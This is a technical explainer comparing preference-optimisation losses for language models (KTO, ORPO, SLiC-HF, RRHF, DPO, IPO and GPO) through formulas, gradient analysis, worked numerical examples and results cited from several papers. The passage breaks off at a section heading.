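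Others see KTO as close to a classifier. Ma and colleagues describe the two objectives as closely related, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives a simplified form of KTO as logistic regression that gives less weight to examples the model is already confident about. But Jung and colleagues' proof doesn't cover KTO itself, which uses σ where cross-entropy uses log σ. KTO's loss on a response can't exceed that response's weight, while DPO's loss has no upper limit, so a low KTO loss doesn't guarantee a low DPO loss.

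Experiments give conflicting results on which version is better. The concave variant of KTO in the ablations is this classifier with KTO's reference point, and it scored 11 points below standard KTO on GSM8K. In tests by Jung and colleagues on Anthropic HH, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did, while the classifier with a halfway threshold beat DPO on the smaller of two models. Those tests used the same learning rate for all methods, which probably put KTO at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher rate than DPO.

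Robustness to wrong labels could explain why σ sometimes beats log σ. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which the loss under the correct label and the loss under the opposite label always add up to a constant K. If a share ε of the labels are wrong at random, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$$

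The wrong labels shrink the loss and add a constant, but the best model stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property because a label that the model confidently contradicts can add an unlimited amount to the loss. KTO's loss has it when the two weights are equal, since σ(βz) and 1 − σ(βz) add up to 1. The theorem about contradictory preferences relies on the same property, with the minority's votes as the wrong labels. KTO's advantage there comes from the sigmoid, and a pairwise loss with a sigmoid would share it.

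Nishimori and colleagues tested such a pairwise loss on Llama-3.2 3B, flipping some of the training labels at random. The figures are win rates against a reference response, averaged over ten generation runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
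| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Flipping labels hurt the sigmoid loss less. It was also 3 points ahead on UltraFeedback without any flips, perhaps because the original labels contain errors. This fits the KTO ablations, where replacing the sigmoid hurt performance most. A linear loss also satisfies the sum rule but did badly in those ablations, so it seems the loss must also level off.

The evidence for KTO is indirect, because Nishimori and colleagues did not test it. Their proof also covers labels that are wrong more often in one direction, but only for pairs, where swapping the two responses evens out the errors. KTO learns from single responses, which can't be swapped, so it has this protection only if good and bad labels are wrong equally often. The proof also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, whereas people make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

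KTO's lead may also depend on the settings. In the Zephyr experiment, DPO barely improved on SFT, so it may have needed different settings or longer training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025) tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO. One of them, APO-Zero, has the same loss as KTO when KTO is trained on split pairs with equal weights and its reference point is fixed at zero. So a sigmoid that levels off was not enough to beat a well-tuned DPO, though standard KTO might have done slightly better with its moving reference point.

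## How does ORPO merge fine-tuning and preference learning?

ORPO teaches a model preferences during supervised fine-tuning. It trains a base model, which has only learned to predict text, on preference pairs in one run, with one loss and no reference model.

### A penalty inside fine-tuning

ORPO was motivated by the OPT-350M experiment, in which fine-tuning on chosen responses also made the rejected ones more probable. Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT is good at moving a model towards the right kind of text but needs a penalty for the wrong style. An older technique, unlikelihood training, discourages repetition by penalising a model for giving high probability to tokens it has just used. It requires a list of unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO uses the whole rejected response as the example to avoid.

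The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second, the preference term, is weighted by λ and shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one.

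Here P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or equivalently the exponential of the length-normalised log-probability, rather than the probability of the whole response. If a response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its total probability is 0.09, but its P is 0.45 and its odds are 0.81. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to, but that would be right only if P were the probability of the whole response. In this example, odds of 0.81 suggest that the model writes the response 45% of the time, when it actually does so 9% of the time.

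Without the geometric mean, the odds would serve no purpose. A 200-token response with a P of 0.45 has a whole-response probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹, so 1 minus that probability is practically 1. The odds would equal the probability, and the odds ratio would reduce to an ordinary probability ratio.

Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting. The SFT term is 0.69, so with λ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.74.

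### The gradient

The gradient of the preference term has two parts. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and when z is the log of the odds ratio OR, σ(−z) equals 1/(1 + OR). The other part is the effect of log P on the log odds, which are log P − log(1 − P). A small increase in log P raises the log odds by 1/(1 − P) times as much. Together,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla\log P(y_w\mid x)}{1-P(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\nabla\log P(y_l\mid x)}{1-P(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

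The derivation in the ORPO paper drops the leading minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the model to favour the rejected response, but the loss itself is correct.

The weight 1/(1 + OR) plays the same role as the weight in DPO. It is 0.5 when the two responses have equal odds, 0.1 when the chosen response has nine times the odds of the rejected one, and 0.9 when the rejected response has nine times the odds of the chosen one.

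The factor 1/(1 − P) amplifies the gradient when P is high, not when it is low, as Hong and colleagues write. The factor is 1.1 at a P of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. This matters little for the chosen response, because as its P approaches 1, the weight 1/(1 + OR) shrinks as fast as the factor grows. For the rejected response nothing offsets the factor, so ORPO sensibly pushes hardest against rejected responses to which the model assigns a very high probability.

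The SFT term is much stronger than the preference term at the usual settings. In the example where P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the SFT term raises the chosen response's log P with a strength of 1. Before weighting by λ, the preference term raises it with a strength of 0.8 and lowers the rejected response's log P with a strength of 0.67. If λ is 0.1, the total upward push on the chosen response is 1.08, while the downward push on the rejected one is only 0.067. Since raising the probability of one response tends to raise that of the other, the rejected response may not become less probable.

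Hong and colleagues varied λ while training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable, but the rejected ones remained almost as probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less so. At 1.0, both became less probable, but the gap between them widened. They also compared the models trained at 0.1 and 1.0 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. The model trained at 1.0 did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on role-play, humanities and science questions.

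### Why odds rather than probabilities?

ORPO uses an odds ratio instead of the simpler probability ratio because Hong and colleagues expected the latter to suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that had not yet learned the task. If the chosen response has a P of 0.5, the rejected response's P must fall to 0.12 to reach an odds ratio of 7.4 (a log ratio of 2), but to 0.07 to reach the same probability ratio. In a test on UltraFeedback with identical hyperparameters, the probability ratio quickly drove the log-probability of rejected responses below −4 per token, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

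The ORPO paper also draws 50,000 pairs of random probabilities and shows that the log odds ratio spreads over a wider range than the log probability ratio, so a smaller change in the model is enough to reduce the loss. But the difference in spread is largely one of scale, since multiplying the log probability ratio by about 1.8 would give it the same standard deviation. The paper shows only multipliers of 0.2 and 1, and a larger one might have given the probability ratio much of the same benefit.

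*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two responses have similar values of P, the log odds ratio is roughly the difference between their length-normalised log-probabilities, divided by 1 − P for the rejected response. In the example, this approximation gives 0.37, and the exact value is 0.41. ORPO's preference term is therefore close to DPO's loss without a reference model, but with length normalisation and a scaling factor that varies from pair to pair. SimPO, a later method that also drops the reference model, uses the same length-normalised difference with a fixed scaling factor and a margin.

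### The original results

The headline results came from training base models with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. The figures are raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | Meta's own, with RLHF | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | Meta's own, with RLHF | 7.70% |
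| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B) | SFT, then DPO | 10.99% |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO | 11.33% |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO, cleaned data | 12.20% |

Zephyr β is the fairest comparison in this table because its developers also started from Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback. They first ran SFT on a separate set of conversations called UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback. ORPO's win rate was 0.34 points higher than Zephyr's with the original UltraFeedback and 1.21 points higher with a cleaned version. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 1 point, so neither lead is clear. Matching Zephyr with one training stage and less data was still a good result in March 2024.

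The wide lead over Llama-2 Chat is weaker evidence about the loss, because Meta trained its chat models on different data. The ORPO models were trained on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings, and a version of GPT-4 also judged the benchmark.

The DPO models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves were weak. Their Phi-2 model with SFT and DPO won fewer than 1% of comparisons, and their Llama-2 model with SFT and DPO produced outputs they could not evaluate. They present this as evidence for ORPO's efficiency, but the baselines more likely failed because something went wrong in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained Llama-7B with SFT and DPO and got answers that GPT-4 could judge.

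The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues trained DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β fixed at 0.1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned DPO on UltraFeedback, their best rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, the highest they tried. By contrast, ORPO's rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ was in the middle of the range they searched for one-stage training.

A second set of experiments used OPT models. The figures show how often a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored ORPO's response higher.

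| Model size | Dataset | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | HH | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| 350M | HH | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.3B | HH | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| 125M | UltraFeedback | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| 350M | UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| 1.3B | UltraFeedback | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison, but it clearly beat DPO only at the largest model size. Hong and colleagues read this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with scale, though three small models are weak evidence for that.

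The training budgets also differed. ORPO could run for up to ten passes through the data, with the best checkpoint chosen by its loss on held-out examples, while SFT ran for one pass and DPO for up to three. DPO's held-out loss usually began to rise by the third pass, so more training would not have helped it at those settings, but the single pass probably held SFT back. PPO had a different handicap, since it was trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model and then evaluated with a larger one.

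### One stage or two?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether merging the two stages helps, which none of these experiments did. They started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and used UltraFeedback throughout, taking its chosen responses as the SFT data so the two-stage runs had no extra examples to learn from. They tuned the learning rate for each set-up and gave one-stage training two passes through the data to match the budget of SFT followed by preference training.

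| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO did more than twice as well as SFT, so the model learned from the rejected responses. Separating fine-tuning from preference learning added another 9 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate. This brought it level with DPO on that measure, though DPO was slightly ahead on the other two.

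The extra stage alone doesn't explain the gain. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then trained with the full ORPO loss, the model scored 13.4, slightly worse than with one-stage ORPO. Dropping the SFT term from the second stage raised the score to 24.1. Fine-tuning and preference learning both help, but doing them at the same time seems to interfere with preference learning.

The best one-stage runs used a λ of 1, the largest value in the search. A larger weight might have narrowed the gap, though 9 points is a large gap to close. Their high λ also suggests that the weights of 0.1 to 0.25 used for the original main results were too low for this kind of task.

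*RainbowPO* offers further evidence against the SFT term. Zhao, Winata and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned, on pairs drawn from its own responses. After one pass, ORPO's length-controlled win rate was 22.91%, almost identical to the starting model's 22.92%, while DPO's was 37.95%. In a separate test, adding an SFT term to a length-normalised form of DPO lowered the win rate from 44.27% to 39.90% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by about 1 point with Llama-3-70B. ORPO also brought little improvement to a fine-tuned model in the KTO paper's experiments.

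One plausible reason is that the SFT term keeps training the model to imitate the chosen response as if it were ideal, when it is only better than the rejected one. This helps while the model is learning to answer questions, but later it may hold the model near the quality of its training data, as RRHF did with Alpaca.

### Does the preference term already contain SFT?

Gorbatovski and colleagues had an algebraic reason to expect that the SFT term was unnecessary. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the values of P for the chosen and rejected responses. Since σ(log odds) is simply P, the preference term expands to

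$$-\log\sigma(\log\mathrm{OR})=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big(P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

The first piece, −log $P_w$, is the SFT loss, so the full ORPO loss contains it twice, with weights 1 and λ. The second piece penalises the model for making the rejected response probable, as unlikelihood training does.

These two pieces alone make up the preference term of another one-stage method, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which treats each pair as two separate yes-or-no classifications. The third piece ties the two responses together in ORPO. It is never positive, so ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. In practice, minimizing ASFT's loss was a poor substitute for minimizing ORPO's. ASFT's preference term scored 16.4 after SFT, compared with 24.1 for ORPO's.

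The algebra is correct, but it overstates how much the preference term acts like SFT, because the third piece cancels part of the first. If $P_w$ is 0.5 and $P_l$ is 0.4, the preference term raises the chosen response's log P with 80% of the strength of the SFT loss. If $P_l$ falls to 0.05, only 10% is left. The preference term therefore acts somewhat like SFT while the two responses have similar probabilities, but it stops once they are far apart, whereas an explicit SFT term never stops. The case for removing the explicit term rests more on the experiment than on the algebra.

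### A temperature for the odds ratio

The original ORPO has no equivalent of DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to the preference term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\mathrm{OR}\big)$$

With β at 1, this is the original loss. With a lower β, the loss keeps more of its strength on pairs that are already in the right order. When the chosen response has nine times the odds of the rejected one, the original loss pushes with a fifth of the strength it had at equal odds. With β at 0.5, the loss pushes with half of its strength at equal odds.

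In these runs, Llama 3.1 8B went through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then preference training on UltraFeedback. Tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points, with the best result at β = 0.5. On TL;DR, tuning β raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 7 points. The best values of β across the chat and summarisation tests ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several runs on the same benchmark, but the win rate rose in both tests.

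The name β causes confusion. In the TRL library, the ORPO setting called "beta" is the weight λ, as noted in a comment in the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Changing it makes the whole preference term stronger or weaker relative to SFT, but does not change how soon the term stops acting on a pair. The name ORPO has also become ambiguous. In the eight-loss comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, it means the preference term with a tuned β, applied after SFT, which differs from the procedure Hong and colleagues proposed.

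### When one stage is still worth it

ORPO's remaining advantages are practical. It takes one training run instead of two, and without a reference model it needs two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four. It also halves the memory needed for model weights. The total memory saving is smaller than the half claimed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, because DPO's frozen reference model has no gradients or optimiser state.

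The preference term also works on its own without a reference model, so a two-stage pipeline can keep most of this saving. It adds an SFT stage, but that stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that after SFT on 5% to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, the preference methods generally reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset. For a chat model, a short fine-tuning run is usually worth doing to avoid losing 9 points.

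ORPO's SFT term may suit tasks where the chosen response is simply the correct answer. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) describes a way to update a fact in a model so that a change made in English carries over to Chinese. Using ORPO after SFT raised the average score across four measures from 83.4 to 86.4. KTO gave a similar improvement. DPO made the model worse, which the paper attributes to its lack of an SFT term, but it did not test DPO with such a term added, so this explanation is untested. *ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses ORPO to teach a small model to favour good reasoning traces over bad ones, with λ set to 1 because the aim is to change how the model reasons and not just its style.

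## What does each objective do to the same pair of responses?

All four losses, and DPO's, are computed from the log-probabilities of stored responses, so one invented pair is enough to show where they differ.

### Before training

In State A of this example, training has not started, so the policy equals the reference model. The chosen response has 10 tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and the rejected response has 20 tokens at −0.9 each, for totals of −10 and −18. Each token of the rejected response is slightly more probable, but the whole response is much less probable because it is twice as long. Throughout, β is 0.1, SLiC-HF's margin is 1 and KTO's two weights are 1.

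SLiC-HF's ranking loss compares the totals:

$$\max(0,\ 1-(-10)+(-18))=\max(0,\,-7)=0$$

The chosen response already leads by 8 nats and needs to lead by only 1, so the ranking loss leaves the pair alone.

RRHF compares the averages, and on that measure the rejected response is ahead:

$$\max(0,\ -0.9-(-1.0))=0.1$$

ORPO also starts from the averages, which give P = e^−1.0 = 0.368 for the chosen response and P = e^−0.9 = 0.407 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.582 and 0.685, and their ratio is 0.849. The preference term is −log σ(log 0.849) = 0.778, slightly above its value of 0.693 at equal odds.

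DPO and KTO measure only how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Here the policy hasn't moved, so both responses have an implicit reward of zero. DPO's loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. KTO's reference point is also zero, so its loss is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5 for each response.

None of these values reflects the quality of the responses. If people had preferred the longer response, SLiC-HF's ranking loss would rise from zero to 1 + 18 − 10 = 9, and RRHF's would fall to zero. ORPO's preference term would drop to 0.615. DPO's and KTO's losses would not change.

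### After training

In State B, training has moved the chosen response's log-probability to −0.8 per token and the rejected one's to −1.3. The totals are −8 and −26, so the implicit rewards are −8 + 10 = 2 and −26 + 18 = −8. Unrelated answers have also become slightly more probable, which puts KTO's reference point at 0.5.

- SLiC-HF: 1 + 8 − 26 is negative, so the ranking loss is still zero.
- RRHF: the chosen response now has the higher average, so the ranking loss is zero.
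- ORPO: P is 0.449 and 0.273, the odds are 0.816 and 0.375, and the odds ratio is 2.18. The preference term is 0.378.
- DPO: the rewards differ by 10 nats, and −log σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.313.
- KTO: the chosen response has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1 × (2 − 0.5)) = 0.463, and the rejected one has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1 × (0.5 + 8)) = 0.299.

SLiC-HF's ranking loss was already zero for this pair in State A, so it could not have moved the pair to State B. Any change must have come from the SFT term or from training on other pairs.

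### Which gradients remain

The gradient of the loss with respect to one token's log-probability shows how strongly each method is still changing the model, which the loss value alone does not. Comparing the gradient's absolute size across methods is not very meaningful because each has its own learning rate, but its change from State A to State B is informative.

DPO pushes every token of both responses with a strength of 0.050 in State A and 0.027 in State B, a drop of nearly half. KTO's strength is 0.025 for both responses in State A, and in State B it stays at 0.025 for the chosen response and falls only to 0.021 for the rejected one. A reward of a few nats is small on KTO's scale, so KTO keeps training on this pair at close to full strength.

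The push from ORPO's preference term, before weighting by λ, falls from 0.086 to 0.057 per chosen token and from 0.046 to 0.022 per rejected token. RRHF's ranking loss pushes with 0.1 per chosen token and 0.05 per rejected token in State A, then stops. RRHF divides by response length, which is 10 tokens for the chosen response and 20 for the rejected one, so both get the same total push. DPO pushes equally on every token, so the longer response gets twice as much in total.

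In State B, only the SFT terms of SLiC-HF and RRHF still train the model on this pair. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same result for SLiC.

The SFT term in RRHF is also stronger than its equal weighting suggests, because Yuan and colleagues define the ranking loss as an average over tokens and the SFT loss as a sum. In State A, each chosen token gets a push of 1 from the SFT term and 0.1 from the ranking loss. For a single pair with a 100-token response, the ratio would be 100 to 1. ORPO averages both terms over tokens. At a λ of 0.1, each chosen token gets a push of 0.1 from the SFT term and 0.009 from the preference term.

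### The design choices

Five choices account for most of these differences. The last two columns leave out the SFT terms.

| Method | Score of a response | Reference model | Function | Responses scored | SFT term | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | total log-probability | no | hinge, margin 1 | in pairs | yes | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF | log-probability per token | no | hinge, no margin | in pairs | yes | 0.100 | 0 |
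| ORPO | log odds, from per-token average | no | log-sigmoid | in pairs | yes | 0.778 | 0.378 |
| KTO | total log-ratio to reference | yes | sigmoid | singly | no | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.463, 0.299 |
| DPO | total log-ratio to reference | yes | log-sigmoid | in pairs | no | 0.693 | 0.313 |

Objectives that use a reference model give both responses in a pair the same score at the start of training. Without a reference model, the initial gap between their scores depends on the SFT model's probabilities and, unless the score is length-normalised, on the lengths of the responses.

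A margin can partly replace a reference model. *RainbowPO* argues that SimPO's margin acts like an imaginary reference model that favours the chosen response by the same amount on every pair. SLiC-HF's margin can be read similarly. A real reference model has a preference that varies from pair to pair, and it would have removed the 8-nat head start in State A.

Scoring responses in pairs and scoring them singly give different results when both responses become less probable together. Suppose the log-probability of each falls another 6 nats after State B, so that the rewards are −4 and −14. The gap is still 10, so DPO's loss stays at 0.313. If the reference point is still 0.5, KTO's loss on the chosen response rises from 0.463 to 0.611, while its loss on the rejected one falls to 0.190. KTO therefore penalizes the drop in the chosen response's probability, while DPO's loss depends only on the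 gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the difference between paired and single scoring functional, because it changes what a loss rewards. They call the choice between a reference ratio and odds structural, because the two come from different derivations. In their experiments, the functional difference mattered more.

### One formula for the pairwise losses

Several papers try to reduce such lists to a single formula. The best-known attempt is generalized preference optimization (GPO), by Tang and colleagues. It describes a loss as a function f of one quantity, the difference between the two implicit rewards:

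$$\mathcal{L}=f(\beta\rho),\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO uses the logistic curve log(1 + e^−βρ). Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant intended to stop DPO from widening gaps without limit, uses the squared curve (βρ − 1)². The loss that the GPO paper calls SLiC uses the hinge max(0, 1 − βρ).

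In State A, ρ is 0, so DPO's loss is 0.693 and the hinge and IPO losses are both 1. In State B, βρ is 1, so DPO's loss falls to 0.313 and the other two fall to zero. If the gap then doubled, DPO would keep widening it, but with a smaller gradient, and the hinge loss would stay at zero. IPO's loss would rise back to 1, and training on it would start to narrow the gap.

The formula shows how a loss can restrain the policy without an explicit KL penalty. Near the start of training, when ρ is small,

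$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the linear term widens the gap between the responses. The squared term holds the policy near the reference model, though only on the stored responses. For DPO, f′(0) is −½ and f″(0) is ¼, so the approximate loss is lowest at ρ = 2/β. For IPO, the values are −2 and 2, and the lowest point is at 1/β. The same β therefore restrains IPO about twice as strongly as DPO. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in a summarisation experiment, where the squared losses performed best at a β of about 1 and most others at about 10. The approximation doesn't work for the hinge loss, which is straight at zero and restrains the policy by abruptly going flat once the gap is large enough.

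Some papers also scale IPO differently. When β is 0.1, *BPO* (2024) sets the target for ρ at 1/(2β), or 5 nats, whereas GPO sets it at 10 nats. Copying β from one paper to another can therefore change the loss even when both papers call it IPO.

Liu and colleagues had connected DPO and SLiC-HF a few months earlier by treating preference learning as classification. The model uses the difference in implicit rewards between two responses to predict which one people preferred. In this view, DPO is logistic regression and SLiC-HF is "almost" a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes. SLiC-HF's original loss has no reference model, so Liu and colleagues added one to complete the match.

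Their framework also covers the source of the pairs, which GPO takes as given. DPO's derivation describes an optimal policy, and ideally the training pairs would be samples from it. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, but statistical rejection sampling comes close. The SFT model generates 64 candidates, and the algorithm accepts each with probability

$$\exp\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

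where r is the candidate's score from a judge model and r_max is the best score among the candidates still available. With β at 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues used, a candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance. A β near zero would keep only the top candidates, and a very large β would keep nearly everything. On TL;DR, choosing eight candidates this way raised the DPO loss's win rate with an AI judge from 69.0% to 71.9%.

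### How well does it cover the other methods?

GPO covers none of the four original losses. At the start of training, ρ is zero for every pair, so any GPO loss must give every pair the same value. In State A, however, swapping the labels changed SLiC-HF's ranking loss from 0 to 9, RRHF's from 0.1 to 0 and ORPO's from 0.778 to 0.615. This also rules these three losses out of the HALO family. KTO passes this test, but it is still not a GPO loss, because its value changed when both responses lost 6 nats and ρ stayed at 10.

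Tang and colleagues use the name SLiC for a hinge loss that includes a reference model, so their loss starts at 1 on a pair where SLiC-HF's ranking loss is zero. The component table in *RainbowPO* also lists SLiC-HF as using the SFT model for reference, and it omits KTO and RRHF.

Reference-free methods that average log-probabilities over tokens, including RRHF, can be treated as if they had a reference model that gives every token the same probability, because the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention this possibility for SimPO. The same assumption doesn't work for SLiC-HF, which compares totals. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a model gives each token a log-probability of about −10.4, so the 10-token difference in length would change SLiC-HF's 8-nat lead into a deficit of 96. To leave the difference between totals unchanged,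 the imaginary model would have to give all responses the same probability, whatever their length.

RRHF still doesn't quite fit GPO, which requires f to slope downwards at zero, where RRHF's hinge has its corner. RRHF can do without a margin only because it has no reference model. If it used a real one, every pair would start at that corner with a ranking loss of zero, leaving nothing to reduce.

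Raheja and Pochhi's theorem covers only DPO, IPO and a SLiC-HF with a reference model, although they present KTO, ORPO and several other methods as special cases of one objective, which they call ΨPO. The ΨPO formula is GPO's with Ψ in place of f. They write out the KTO and ORPO losses separately without giving a Ψ for either, and the tests above show that none exists.

They place RRHF with methods based on the Plackett-Luce model, but RRHF's loss doesn't match that model either. For two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. Applied to RRHF's scores, it would give a loss of 0.744 in State A and 0.474 in State B, while RRHF's ranking loss is 0.1 in State A and zero in State B.

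The framework's formula doesn't apply to all four methods, so the framework works better as a set of questions to ask about each one: what model of preference it assumes, what keeps the policy from drifting, and where the training responses come from.

### A looser formula

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, allows more variation:

$$\mathcal{L}=-m\big(h_w(\log\pi_w)-h_l(\log\pi_l)\big)-\Lambda(\log\pi_w)$$

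Here π_w and π_l are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The functions h turn log-probabilities into scores, m shapes the difference between the scores, and Λ is an optional SFT term. SLiC-HF fits this form if its SFT target is the chosen response, and RRHF fits when taken one pair at a time. ORPO isn't in the paper's table, but it also fits, with log odds as the scores.

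KTO fits the formula only because m can be a straight line, which reduces the formula to a sum of two separate losses. Almost any method would fit if that is allowed. The KTO entry in the table also has a sign error and, as written, would make bad responses more probable.

The formula is useful because it predicts what one training step does to each response, which the loss alone doesn't reveal. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let d_w and d_l be the per-token strengths worked out earlier, including any SFT term. For a small step of size η,

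$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx\eta\big(d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx\eta\big(d_w\,g_w\!\cdot g_l-d_l\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the same change to the model would make both responses more likely, as happens when they share much of their wording. Making one response less likely then makes the other less likely too, an effect the paper calls gradient entanglement.

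Suppose the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have lengths of 10 and 20 and an inner product of 150. DPO weights the two gradients equally, with opposite signs, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to 100 − 150 = −50 and the rejected one's in proportion to 150 − 400 = −250. The gap widens, but both responses become less probable.

An SFT term increases d_w alone. When d_w is three times d_l, the changes are +150 and +50, so both responses become more probable. In State A, the actual ratio of d_w to d_l is 22 for RRHF and 24 for ORPO with a λ of 0.1, so both responses are likely to become more probable whenever they are similar. In the TL;DR runs by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, the chosen summaries became steadily more probable under RRHF, as they had under SLiC-HF.

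Dividing by length also changes the ratio of d_w to d_l. SimPO, for example, averages over tokens and has no SFT term. Because the chosen response is half as long as the rejected one, such a method makes d_w twice d_l. The changes are then +50 and −100, which is the ideal outcome. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues conclude that length normalisation helps when the two responses differ greatly in length.

That benefit depends on how the gradients grow with length. In the example, doubling the length doubled the gradient, but if the gradients of different tokens point in largely unrelated directions, it only doubles the gradient's square. If the squares are 100 and 200 and the product is 120, DPO again lowers both responses, by 20 and 80, but averaging now raises both, by 80 and 40.

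## Which objective does best when everything else is held equal?

The papers that introduced the four methods can't settle whether the differences between their losses affect the quality of the trained models, because the teams used different models, data and judges, and most of them ran rival methods with default or borrowed settings.

The ranking of objectives can reverse between papers even when the model, data and benchmark match. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Mistral 7B after Zephyr's SFT stage, trained it on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used almost exactly the same setup. The figures are raw win rates.

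| Training | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| ORPO | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 9.1 |

The starting models were about equally good, yet KTO beat DPO by 4.7 points in one study and lost to it by 3.4 in the other. The most likely reason is tuning, since Meng and colleagues searched for good settings for every method and DPO is sensitive to its settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied DPO's β on the same base model. A β of 0.01 worked fairly well, but every other value did much worse on MT-Bench, and some left the model worse than SFT alone.

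### The four methods side by side

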